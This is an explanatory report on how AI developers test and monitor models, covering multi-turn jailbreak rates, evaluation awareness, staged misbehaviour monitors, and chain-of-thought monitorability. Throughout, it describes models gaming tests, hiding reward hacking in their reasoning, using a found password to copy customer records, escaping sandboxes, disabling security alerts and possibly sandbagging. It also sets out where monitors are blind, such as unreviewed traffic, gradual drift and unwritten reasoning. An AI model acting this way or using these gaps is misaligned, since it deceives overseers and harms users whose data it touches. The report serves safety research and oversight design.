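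Outside reviewers have questioned how well Anthropic's assessments catch problems. Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk of misalignment, a conclusion that relies on the assessment being good at catching such tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis arguing that neither capability evaluations nor exercises with planted faults strongly support claims of this kind. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, raised a similar objection to Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It noted some low-severity misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more.

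### When the tests differ from real use

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble how people will use the model. Red-team tests often meet neither condition. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 scenarios, each worded 100 ways, and the model responds to all versions of a scenario the same way, the company has run only 100 independent trials. The upper bound is then 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

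A mismatch between tests and real use can do more damage, because running more trials won't correct it. Suppose a company tests only single messages and finds no failures in 10,000 trials. In real use, 5 per cent of conversations involve a user who gradually escalates, and the model gives in to a fifth of those users. It will then fail in 1 per cent of all conversations, or 10,000 in a million, although the test results seemed to rule out more than 300 in a million.

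Tests by the technology company Cisco suggest that mismatches this large occur. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models with about 30,000 single messages and more than 1,400 longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in a low single-digit percentage of single-message tests, but in nearly 25 per cent of longer conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro the rate rose from about 18 to 73 per cent, and for Anthropic's Claude models it rose from low single digits to between 11 and 16 per cent. Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in longer conversations. Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest failure rate in longer conversations, about 8 per cent. A buyer who ranked the models by their single-message scores would have got the order wrong, and applying a standard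 correction to those scores would not have fixed it.

How people use a model can matter as much as the length of the conversation. Cisco found that Grok 4.1 Fast had a failure rate of 88 per cent in longer attacks, and that switching on its reasoning mode roughly halved this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, Anthropic's testers found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. The model had learned to refuse in conversation but did not refuse as reliably when working with software.

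Anthropic's November 2026 paper addresses several of these problems. Anthropic's main objection to single-prompt tests is that people extract harmful information gradually. In a sentence Ryan quotes, Anthropic writes that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Each question may look harmless alone while the whole conversation reveals a plan to exploit somebody. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time.

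Kumari explains that Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong in each reply, independent of the others. A grader who scored replies separately would pass 98 per cent of them, but the model would go wrong at least once in 18 per cent of ten-reply conversations.

The paper also argues against using refusals as the measure of safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well but leave a person in crisis without support. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also wants them to use new and varied test questions, because old ones may be in a model's training data, and to check AI graders against human experts. An AI grader may favour long answers or answers from its own company's models, and may pass a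 dangerous answer because it includes a warning.

These recommendations come from Anthropic's experience. Following them narrows the gap between tests and real use but doesn't close it, because the tests still use an AI model in place of a real user, and the model under test may notice.

### When the model recognises the test

Models were already good at noticing tests in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 when the transcripts showed agents at work. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests.

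Researchers at OpenAI use the word "metagaming" for a broader habit of reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or oversee a task, beyond anything in the task itself. They found that it increased during some of the training that makes models more capable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found metagaming in 62 to 76 per cent of samples from traditional alignment tests but in only 0.12 per cent of real traffic. Tests built from real conversations came much closer to the real-traffic figure.

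A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so the test can make it look safer than it is. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the share of cases in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. The training might have made o3 more honest, or better at recognising when to appear honest.

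Awareness rose by about 2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by more than 12. On these figures alone, the extra awareness seems too small to explain most of the fall, unless o3 often recognised tests without mentioning it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought. That shows that awareness affected behaviour, but not how much of the original improvement it accounted for.

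*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, found the opposite pattern. It compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of cases in which agents wrote that they were being tested ranged, depending on the model, from 57 to 84 per cent in the test and from 5 to 24 per cent in real use.

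Whether agents respected warnings depended on what they thought was being tested. They respected them 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test concerned warnings, and 22.8 per cent when they thought it concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The mistake is understandable, because an agent that expects planted instructions has a reason to ignore text telling it to stop, and a genuine warning looks much like a planted instruction.

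That comparison could be misleading because the agents that guessed correctly might have been more careful anyway. Hsu and Arnesen therefore told agents what to believe. Telling them only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance. Telling them the evaluation's correct purpose raised performance substantially, and telling them the wrong purpose lowered it.

A model that tries to please the tester can look less safe than it is if it misunderstands what the tester wants. So a company cannot correct for evaluation awareness by making the usual assumption that real behaviour will always be somewhat worse than the score. Still, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help a company choose between two models, but not estimate how often either would ignore a warning.

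According to Infobae, the researchers cautioned that the test cases and real cases matched only approximately, and that six models are a small sample. The study also covered only one kind of behaviour in one company's models. It gives little reassurance about a model that deliberately hides a dangerous aim, because such a model would try to work out the purpose of a test and would benefit if it succeeded.

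Other research is similarly mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing models' awareness of being tested shifted their behaviour in different directions depending on the model, and another in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on several freely available models. Developers therefore need to measure how awareness affects each model, as well as how common it is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (12 November 2026), cheema criticised the Mythos 5.2 system card for offering little on the size or direction of the effect, although readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness to a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts.

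A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort measurements of its abilities. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, on a person's instructions or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of release. More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A company that reruns last year's test on this year's model may therefore get a different score even if the new model would treat users exactly as the old one did.

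## What does monitoring for abnormal behaviour catch, and what does it miss?

Monitoring checks a model's behaviour during real work, so it doesn't depend on somebody inventing a realistic test. But harmful actions are so rare among millions of ordinary ones that even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. A monitor designed around known faults may also miss new ones.

### How monitors decide that something looks wrong

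Anomaly detection in the strict sense starts from normal activity. Suppose the company in the billing case counts how many files each coding agent reads and how many it changes during a task. The detector learns the average of each count, how much each one varies, and how the two vary together. It then measures how far a new session lies from the average, often with the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

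Here x is the list of measurements from the new session and μ is the list of averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences that are common in normal work and more weight to rare ones.

Agents that read many files usually change many too, so suppose the correlation between the two counts is 0.8. An agent that reads and changes more files than average, each by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), has a distance of about 1.05. Another agent reads one standard deviation more than average but changes one standard deviation fewer. Each count is ordinary on its own, but the combination is unusual, so the distance is about 3.16. If normal activity follows a bell-shaped distribution, only 0.7 per cent of harmless sessions lie at least that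 far out. The distance measures only how unusual a session is, so it can't show whether the second agent is searching the company's files for something it shouldn't have or reading carefully before a small repair.

An activation probe starts from examples of a known fault. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The list h holds the numbers in one of the model's internal layers while the model processes a token, which is a word or part of a word. To build a probe for deception, researchers record h while the model is deceiving someone and while it is being honest. A fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive examples score near 1 and honest ones near 0. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results, adds b and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88,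 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The company sets the threshold score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more of the deception but also causes more false alarms.

A probe takes little extra compute to run because the model has already computed h. But it learns whatever the labelled examples have in common. If every deceptive example involves lying to a customer, the probe may not react when an agent hides copied records from an engineer. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a weakness in the task instead of doing it properly. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, which is useful for detecting a fault that developers can already describe and produce on demand.

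An AI reviewer is a language model that reads the transcript of an agent's work and judges it against instructions. It can take context into account, such as whether a database login makes sense in a test repair or whether the user permitted it. Its instructions usually list known kinds of problems, but it can also flag problems that aren't listed. It is much slower and more expensive than a probe.

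### OpenAI's monitoring system, stage by stage

OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the monitoring system that followed. The system has four automated stages, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The early stages cover a lot of activity with little computing per case, and the later ones use more computing on fewer cases.

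Stage 0 consists of activation probes, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It also sends the next stage a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI (2026) reports in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour.

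Some work skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* lists reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models and the internal use of Codex, and attributes the exception to the sensitivity of the probes without elaborating. Because this work skips the probes, faults they can't detect still reach the reviewer, but the reviewer has far more to read.

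The AI reviewer, stage 1, checks the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context the agent had when acting, so it can judge the action by what the agent knew at the time. For work that skips the probes, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn, when the agent hands back control, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. The reviewer relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

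If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over at stage 2. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check what an evaluation was meant to test, and run code in an isolated environment. In the billing case, it could go back to the engineer's request, confirm that nobody had authorised the database login, and find the point where the monitored agent read the password. OpenAI uses one investigator to look for security incidents that need someone to intervene, such as an escape from a sandbox, and another to look for alignment-related behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger.

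Stage 3 applies only to sensitive work, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation that the agent did not write, such as network logs, other system records and information from past incidents. If the billing agent's final message left out the database, the network log would still show the connection, provided the logging worked. After this comparison, the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. Alignment reviewers compare reports from many cases to find recurring patterns.

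High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. But Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every alert. Only alerts about training runs for the most advanced models can page someone at night. Most others page people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. The billing agent's work is closest to internal Codex traffic, so the monitor might detect the copied records promptly without paging anyone.

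OpenAI also monitors some customers' use of its most capable models, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to its own staff. Where the product allows it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. This works better when a customer's agent misbehaves than when a user misuses the model, because the person reviewing the alert may be the one who asked for the harmful action.

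### A million steps, ten of them harmful

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but Diario TI notes that the October post gives no detection rates. A hypothetical example can still show why the company uses several stages.

Suppose agents take a million steps in a day and ten of them are harmful. Probes catch 95 per cent of the harmful steps and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the harmless ones. An AI reviewer then examines the flagged steps. It catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. An investigating agent examines the steps still flagged, and it catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

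| Point in the process | Harmful steps left | Harmless steps left | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the probes | 9.5 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Flagged by the reviewer | 8.55 | 200 | 1 in 24 |
| Flagged by the investigator | 7.7 | 10 | 43 per cent |

People receive about 18 alerts, of which 8 are real. If the probes sent their alerts directly to people, someone would have to read 20,000 false alarms to find nine or ten real alerts.

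The probes are not especially inaccurate. They produce so many false alarms because harmful steps are rare. If π is the share of steps that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

When only 1 in 100,000 cases is a real problem, halving the false-positive rate would almost double the share of alerts that are real, while catching every real problem would hardly change it.

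The stages also reduce recall. A harmful step reaches a person only if every stage flags it, so the overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 77 per cent, which is lower than that of any single stage. In the earlier calculations about combining checks, by contrast, any check could raise the alarm, so each one could catch what the others had missed.

The same three detectors could work side by side, with any of them able to alert a person. If their errors were independent, together they would miss only 0.05 per cent of harmful steps, but they would raise about 78,000 false alarms a day. A company could call either arrangement three-layer monitoring, but only the side-by-side one provides defence in depth, where one detector makes up for another's failure. OpenAI's system mostly uses the other arrangement, although the random sample and the work that skips the probes give the reviewer a chance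 to catch what the probes would miss.

Harmless steps that look suspicious to a probe may also look suspicious to a reviewer, so the two can raise the same false alarms, just as they can miss the same problems. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5 per cent of these harmless steps instead of 1 per cent, people would receive 58 alerts instead of 18. At twenty minutes each, checking the alerts would take more than 19 hours instead of 6.

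### Can monitors find unfamiliar faults?

As NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe OpenAI's system, the probes and reviewers look for signs of bad behaviour, and no stage measures how far behaviour departs from a learned picture of normal work, as strict anomaly detection would. The comparison with network logs is the closest to strict anomaly detection, because a mismatch between the logs and the transcript can reveal a problem that nobody identified in advance. Strict anomaly detection would also work poorly in an AI company, where people are always giving agents new kinds of work and most unusual sessions are harmless. Detecting unfamiliar faults therefore depends largely on the general judgement of AI reviewers.

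Sheahan (2026) tested that judgement in an OpenAI study, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for ones where the user's mood had worsened. They then considered, without a list of faults to look for, whether ChatGPT had caused this by doing something wrong. ChatGPT was roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, in conversations where the user's mood worsened.

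One user asked ChatGPT for a small program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, with no backup. The mistake surfaced only when the user ran the code and complained. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work. The judges also flagged a conversation in which ChatGPT had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. They noticed it because the user's messages expressed distress, and Sheahan calls the catch fortunate.

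Sheahan also measured the judges on a test set with more problems than ordinary use would contain. More capable models were better at finding real problems while avoiding false alarms. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's o3, which did better than the older o1, because the better models found a larger share of the real problems. GPT-5's estimates of each problem's severity were also the closest to those of human experts.

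The method works for faults that upset somebody, even if the person doesn't realise what went wrong. It would help less with an agent that works alone for hours, or with one whose misconduct pleases the user. The engineer in the billing case, for example, was presumably happy to see her test pass. Sheahan's judges also reproduced well-known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This is evidence that they detect real faults, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones they missed.

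OpenAI's 5 per cent sample deals with a different part of the problem, because even a good reviewer can't judge activity that it never receives. Suppose the probes always miss a certain behaviour and the later stages always recognise it. If the system samples each occurrence independently, the chance of detecting the behaviour at least once in n occurrences is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of activity is sampled and later stages recognise every sampled occurrence of a behaviour, the chance of catching it at least once is 5 per cent after one occurrence, 51 per cent after 14 and 95 per cent after 59. A 10 per cent sample would reach 95 per cent after 29 occurrences, but the reviewer would have twice as much activity to read. If the later stages recognised the behaviour only half the time, the 5 per cent sample would need 119 occurrences to reach 95 per cent.

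So the sample can reveal a bad habit, such as agents regularly using passwords they find, and the company can then build a probe for it. The sample offers almost no protection against a fault that does serious damage the first time. The formula also holds only if each occurrence is sampled separately. If the system sampled whole sessions, a thousand occurrences in one session would provide only one chance of detection.

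Sampling also adds false alarms. In the million-step example, a 5 per cent sample would give the reviewer another 49,000 harmless steps. If the false-positive rates stayed the same, about 25 more false alerts would reach people, raising the total from 18 to 42. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the reviewer should usually classify a step as harmless if the probes did.

### What monitoring costs

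Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute (the computing needed to run the models) that it monitors. The overhead varies between kinds of work. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the 20 per cent applies only to the work that the system covers. If that work made up half of a company's inference, the overhead would be 10 per cent of the total. OpenAI has promised not to bill customers for the overhead. The estimate dates from August 2026, and OpenAI was still extending the system in October.

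An example with invented figures shows where such an overhead might come from. Suppose an AI reviewer needs half as much computing as the work it reads, so reviewing everything would add 50 per cent. If probes first selected 2 per cent of the work, and the reviewer also read a random 5 per cent of the rest, it would read 6.9 per cent of the work and add about 3.5 per cent. But if a third of the work skipped the probes and was reviewed in full, the added computing would rise to 19 per cent, nearly all of it from that third. In this example, the choice of which work gets a full review affects the added computing far more than the size of the random sample.

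The choice of reviewing model affects the share of cases a monitor catches, as well as its cost. OpenAI found that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those using the related models Terra or Luna. Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, part of the advantage came from instructions written to suit Sol.

### Misuse spread over many requests

A monitor that scores one request at a time tends to miss an attack split into harmless-looking questions. Account-level monitoring instead combines weak evidence from everything an account has done.

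Suppose a warning sign, such as a question about avoiding detection, appears in 10 per cent of requests from harmless accounts and 30 per cent of requests from accounts whose users are planning an attack. Checking a single request for the sign is nearly useless, because it would catch only 30 per cent of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Over 50 requests, though, a harmless account will show the sign an average of 5 times and a dangerous one an average of 15 times. If the requests are independent and the company flags every account that shows the sign at least 11 times, it will catch 92 per cent of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flag 0.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

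The rarity of misuse is a problem here too. Among a million accounts, a false-positive rate of 0.9 per cent produces about 9,000 false alarms, so the company still needs a further stage to review flagged accounts. An attacker can also open several accounts and keep each one below the threshold. Investigators then have to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details, similar wording or a common network address.

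In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool that looks for patterns of this kind. Anthropic's Claude model summarises conversations, and Clio groups similar ones so that analysts can study the groups without reading each conversation. Anthropic reported that Clio had helped it find a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke its rules. OpenAI's stages narrow a large volume of activity to individual suspicious cases, whereas Clio looks for patterns across all of it. Clio is therefore better suited to finding coordinated misuse, but less suited to stopping an agent in the middle of a task.

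Any method that combines requests needs a record of them. OpenAI has agreed to keep no data from some customers. Its monitor for outside use operates within those agreements, which can limit the context available to it.

### Activity that the monitor doesn't cover

A monitor's recall applies only to the activity it examines. If a monitor covers 90 per cent of agents' work and detects 77 per cent of the harmful steps there, it detects about 69 per cent of all harmful steps, and less if agents or attackers deliberately act in the unmonitored 10 per cent.

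The Hugging Face attack began during cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may also have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the company now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

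Monitoring that covers most activity still leaves gaps. For instance, outside programmers can reach OpenAI's models through different interfaces, and the October system covered requests with tools through the Responses interface but not through Chat Completions. A gap like this may be reasonable if the uncovered work is less dangerous, but somebody has to check that it stays less dangerous as models and customers change.

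### Harm that looks ordinary

Some harm comes from a series of steps that would each pass inspection. A reviewer that saw only the billing agent's last step might notice nothing wrong. OpenAI's investigating agent can read the whole history, but it starts only after something else has raised suspicion. A monitoring system could therefore miss a plan that an agent carries out slowly over many sessions, even if the system would have recognised the plan from all the steps together.

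Anomaly detectors can miss gradual change because developers have to update the baseline for normal activity as people's work changes. Suppose a detector compares the number of customer records an agent copies each day with the average of the previous ten days, and flags any figure more than 50 per cent above it. An agent that copies 5 per cent more every day never exceeds its recent average by more than about 30 per cent. After 60 days, it is copying nearly 19 times as many records as at the start, without triggering an alert. A fixed baseline would have flagged the agent on the ninth day, but it would also flag teams whose legitimate use of agents was growing.

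The same changes make it harder to tell whether a new model behaves better than the previous one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that differences in users, tasks and settings complicate such comparisons, and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. A fall in alerts might mean that the new model misbehaves less, that people have given it easier work, or that the monitor no longer detects its misbehaviour. Safeguards that block an action also limit what the company can learn from monitoring. If a sandbox stops the billing agent from reaching the database, the monitor can record the attempt but not what the agent would have done with the records.

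### Alerts that nobody acts on in time

People who receive many false alarms tend to give each one less attention. OpenAI's limits on paging are a sensible response, but they also mean that an accurate alert may wait until morning. By October 2026 the company was working on a safeguard that would automatically pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. In August it had only expected its teams to pause the activity themselves. An automatic pause does not depend on anyone being awake, but every false alarm that nobody dismisses then interrupts legitimate work.

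An agent can also interfere with the alerts. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts, apparently because it misunderstood the instruction rather than to evade monitoring. A company can reduce this risk by sending alerts through a channel the agent has no permission to change.

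When a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI continues training, keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged. NDTV Profit explains that if a model loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up. OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. The policy helps keep the monitor useful, but training may reinforce detected misconduct if it earned a high score. OpenAI therefore has to discourage the behaviour by other means, and it is also improving the reward models that score its systems during training so that they penalise unsafe actions.

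Checking actions after they happen also leaves time for harm. In September 2026 OpenAI's monitors flagged a real escape from an isolated training environment within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Other cases could take much longer. If the reviewer runs every 30 minutes, an alert takes 15 minutes to reach someone, and that person has 30 minutes to decide whether it is false, the agent could keep working for 75 minutes after the first harmful step. At one step every five seconds, it would take 900 steps in that time, and copying the customer records would need only a few.

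## What can a model's reasoning and internal activity reveal?

The billing agent's commands show that it logged in to the customer database, but not whether it knew that it had no permission. The company needs to find out before it can choose a fix, which would be clearer instructions if the agent misread the existing ones, or further training if it understood the rule and broke it. Evidence of what the agent knew can come from its written reasoning or from the activity inside the model.

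### Why written reasoning exposes intent

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and work from them. A model planning complicated sabotage would therefore have to write out some of the plan, where a monitor could read it.

Models also write out reasoning they don't need, because training has made it a habit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this habit from a need to write, and notes that existing evaluations did not. The difference affects how long the safeguard will last, because a habit can fade in the next round of training, while a need lasts until the model can do the task without writing.

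*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) judges a model's written reasoning by its legibility and coverage. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, used an AI rater to score both. They checked the rater on reasoning they had deliberately degraded, then applied it to several advanced models, which scored highly.

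High coverage is limited evidence of why a model chose an answer, because the model can write a complete and sensible argument for an answer it chose for some other reason. Emmons and colleagues present their method as a supplement to tests against deliberately evasive models, not a replacement for them.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test. Astra performs a task, and a second model, acting as the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. A grader knows the right answer. The questions come in three types:

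- The testers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced Astra's answer.
- Astra solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- Astra's output has some property that the testers can measure, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is the product of two rates. A monitor that detects 80 per cent of cheating cases and correctly clears 90 per cent of honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would detect all the cheating but clear none of the honest cases, so it would score zero.

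The testers showed the monitor different views of the same work. When it saw only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning, and more often wrote little or none. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, most of the gap disappeared.

In a few tests, Astra did not plainly state what it was doing or why. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification for them. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor looking for an admission would miss the workaround whether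 or not the concealment was deliberate.

A monitor given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but part of the improvement came from a test in which both models smuggled out confidential figures and Astra hid them more clumsily. When monitors were given both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's are in daily use, their scores were generally lower for Astra than for Sol.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model, acknowledges the decline and concludes that the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. In the system card, OpenAI warns that if later models decline as much, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new evidence that models behave well outside training, but the card doesn't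 state the limit. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a critical commentary, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI gives it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model's written reasoning as a good reflection of what it goes on to do. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that reading the chain of thought can't detect reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that many of the evaluators were models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

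### Can a model control what it writes?

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to evade a monitor. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so a fair comparison needs reasoning of similar length. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent.

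Astra can control the style of its reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside text about something else. When a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, that reasoning apparently still has to appear where a monitor can see it. The danger lies in tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the length of task that its models can manage this way. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes led it to write disproportionately little.

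The billing agent's misconduct would probably be one of the easy tasks. Using a password from a settings file takes no planning, so a model like Astra could do it without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

### Why companies keep the chain of thought from graders

OpenAI leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags its reasoning, because punishing the model for admitting misconduct could teach it to hide the misconduct.

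In every 100 attempts at a coding task, a model works honestly in 60, cheats and admits it in its reasoning in 30, and cheats without admitting it in 10. Cheating earns a score of 1, while honest work sometimes fails and averages 0.5. The company now has an automatic grader read the reasoning and give 0 to every attempt in which the model admits to cheating. After each round of training, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its score.

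| Rounds of training | Honest | Cheats and admits it | Cheats silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 43% | 0% | 57% |

From the first round onwards, the grader finds no cheating. At that point cheating has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent, so a company that measured the result only once might conclude that the method works. Two rounds later, the model cheats in more than half of all attempts and never admits it.

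The outcome depends on whether anything else can catch silent cheating. If a separate check of the finished code gave more than half of the silent cheats a score of 0, their average would drop below 0.5 and honest work would score higher. Training against misconduct is therefore much safer when the evidence comes from the model's actions rather than from what it wrote about them.

Keeping the reasoning away from graders has not been enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's chain of thought was under no significant direct grading pressure, yet Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but has found that this control rose together with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. Indirect pressure is also possible, since a reward for concise answers might teach a model to reason concisely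 too, but OpenAI has not identified this as the cause.

A model's architecture can also reduce how much of its reasoning it needs to write out. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more reasoning without text. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

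### Finding a concept inside a model and changing it

A model's internal activity exists whether or not the model writes anything down. Interpretability researchers often look for a direction in this activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. As when building a probe, they record h, the list of numbers in one layer, on honest and dishonest examples. They then subtract one average from the other:

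v = average of h over honest examples − average of h over dishonest examples.

An activation probe stops at reading h. Researchers who want to know whether a concept affects the model's behaviour have to intervene, which they can do by adding a multiple of v to h while the model works:

h′ = h + αv.

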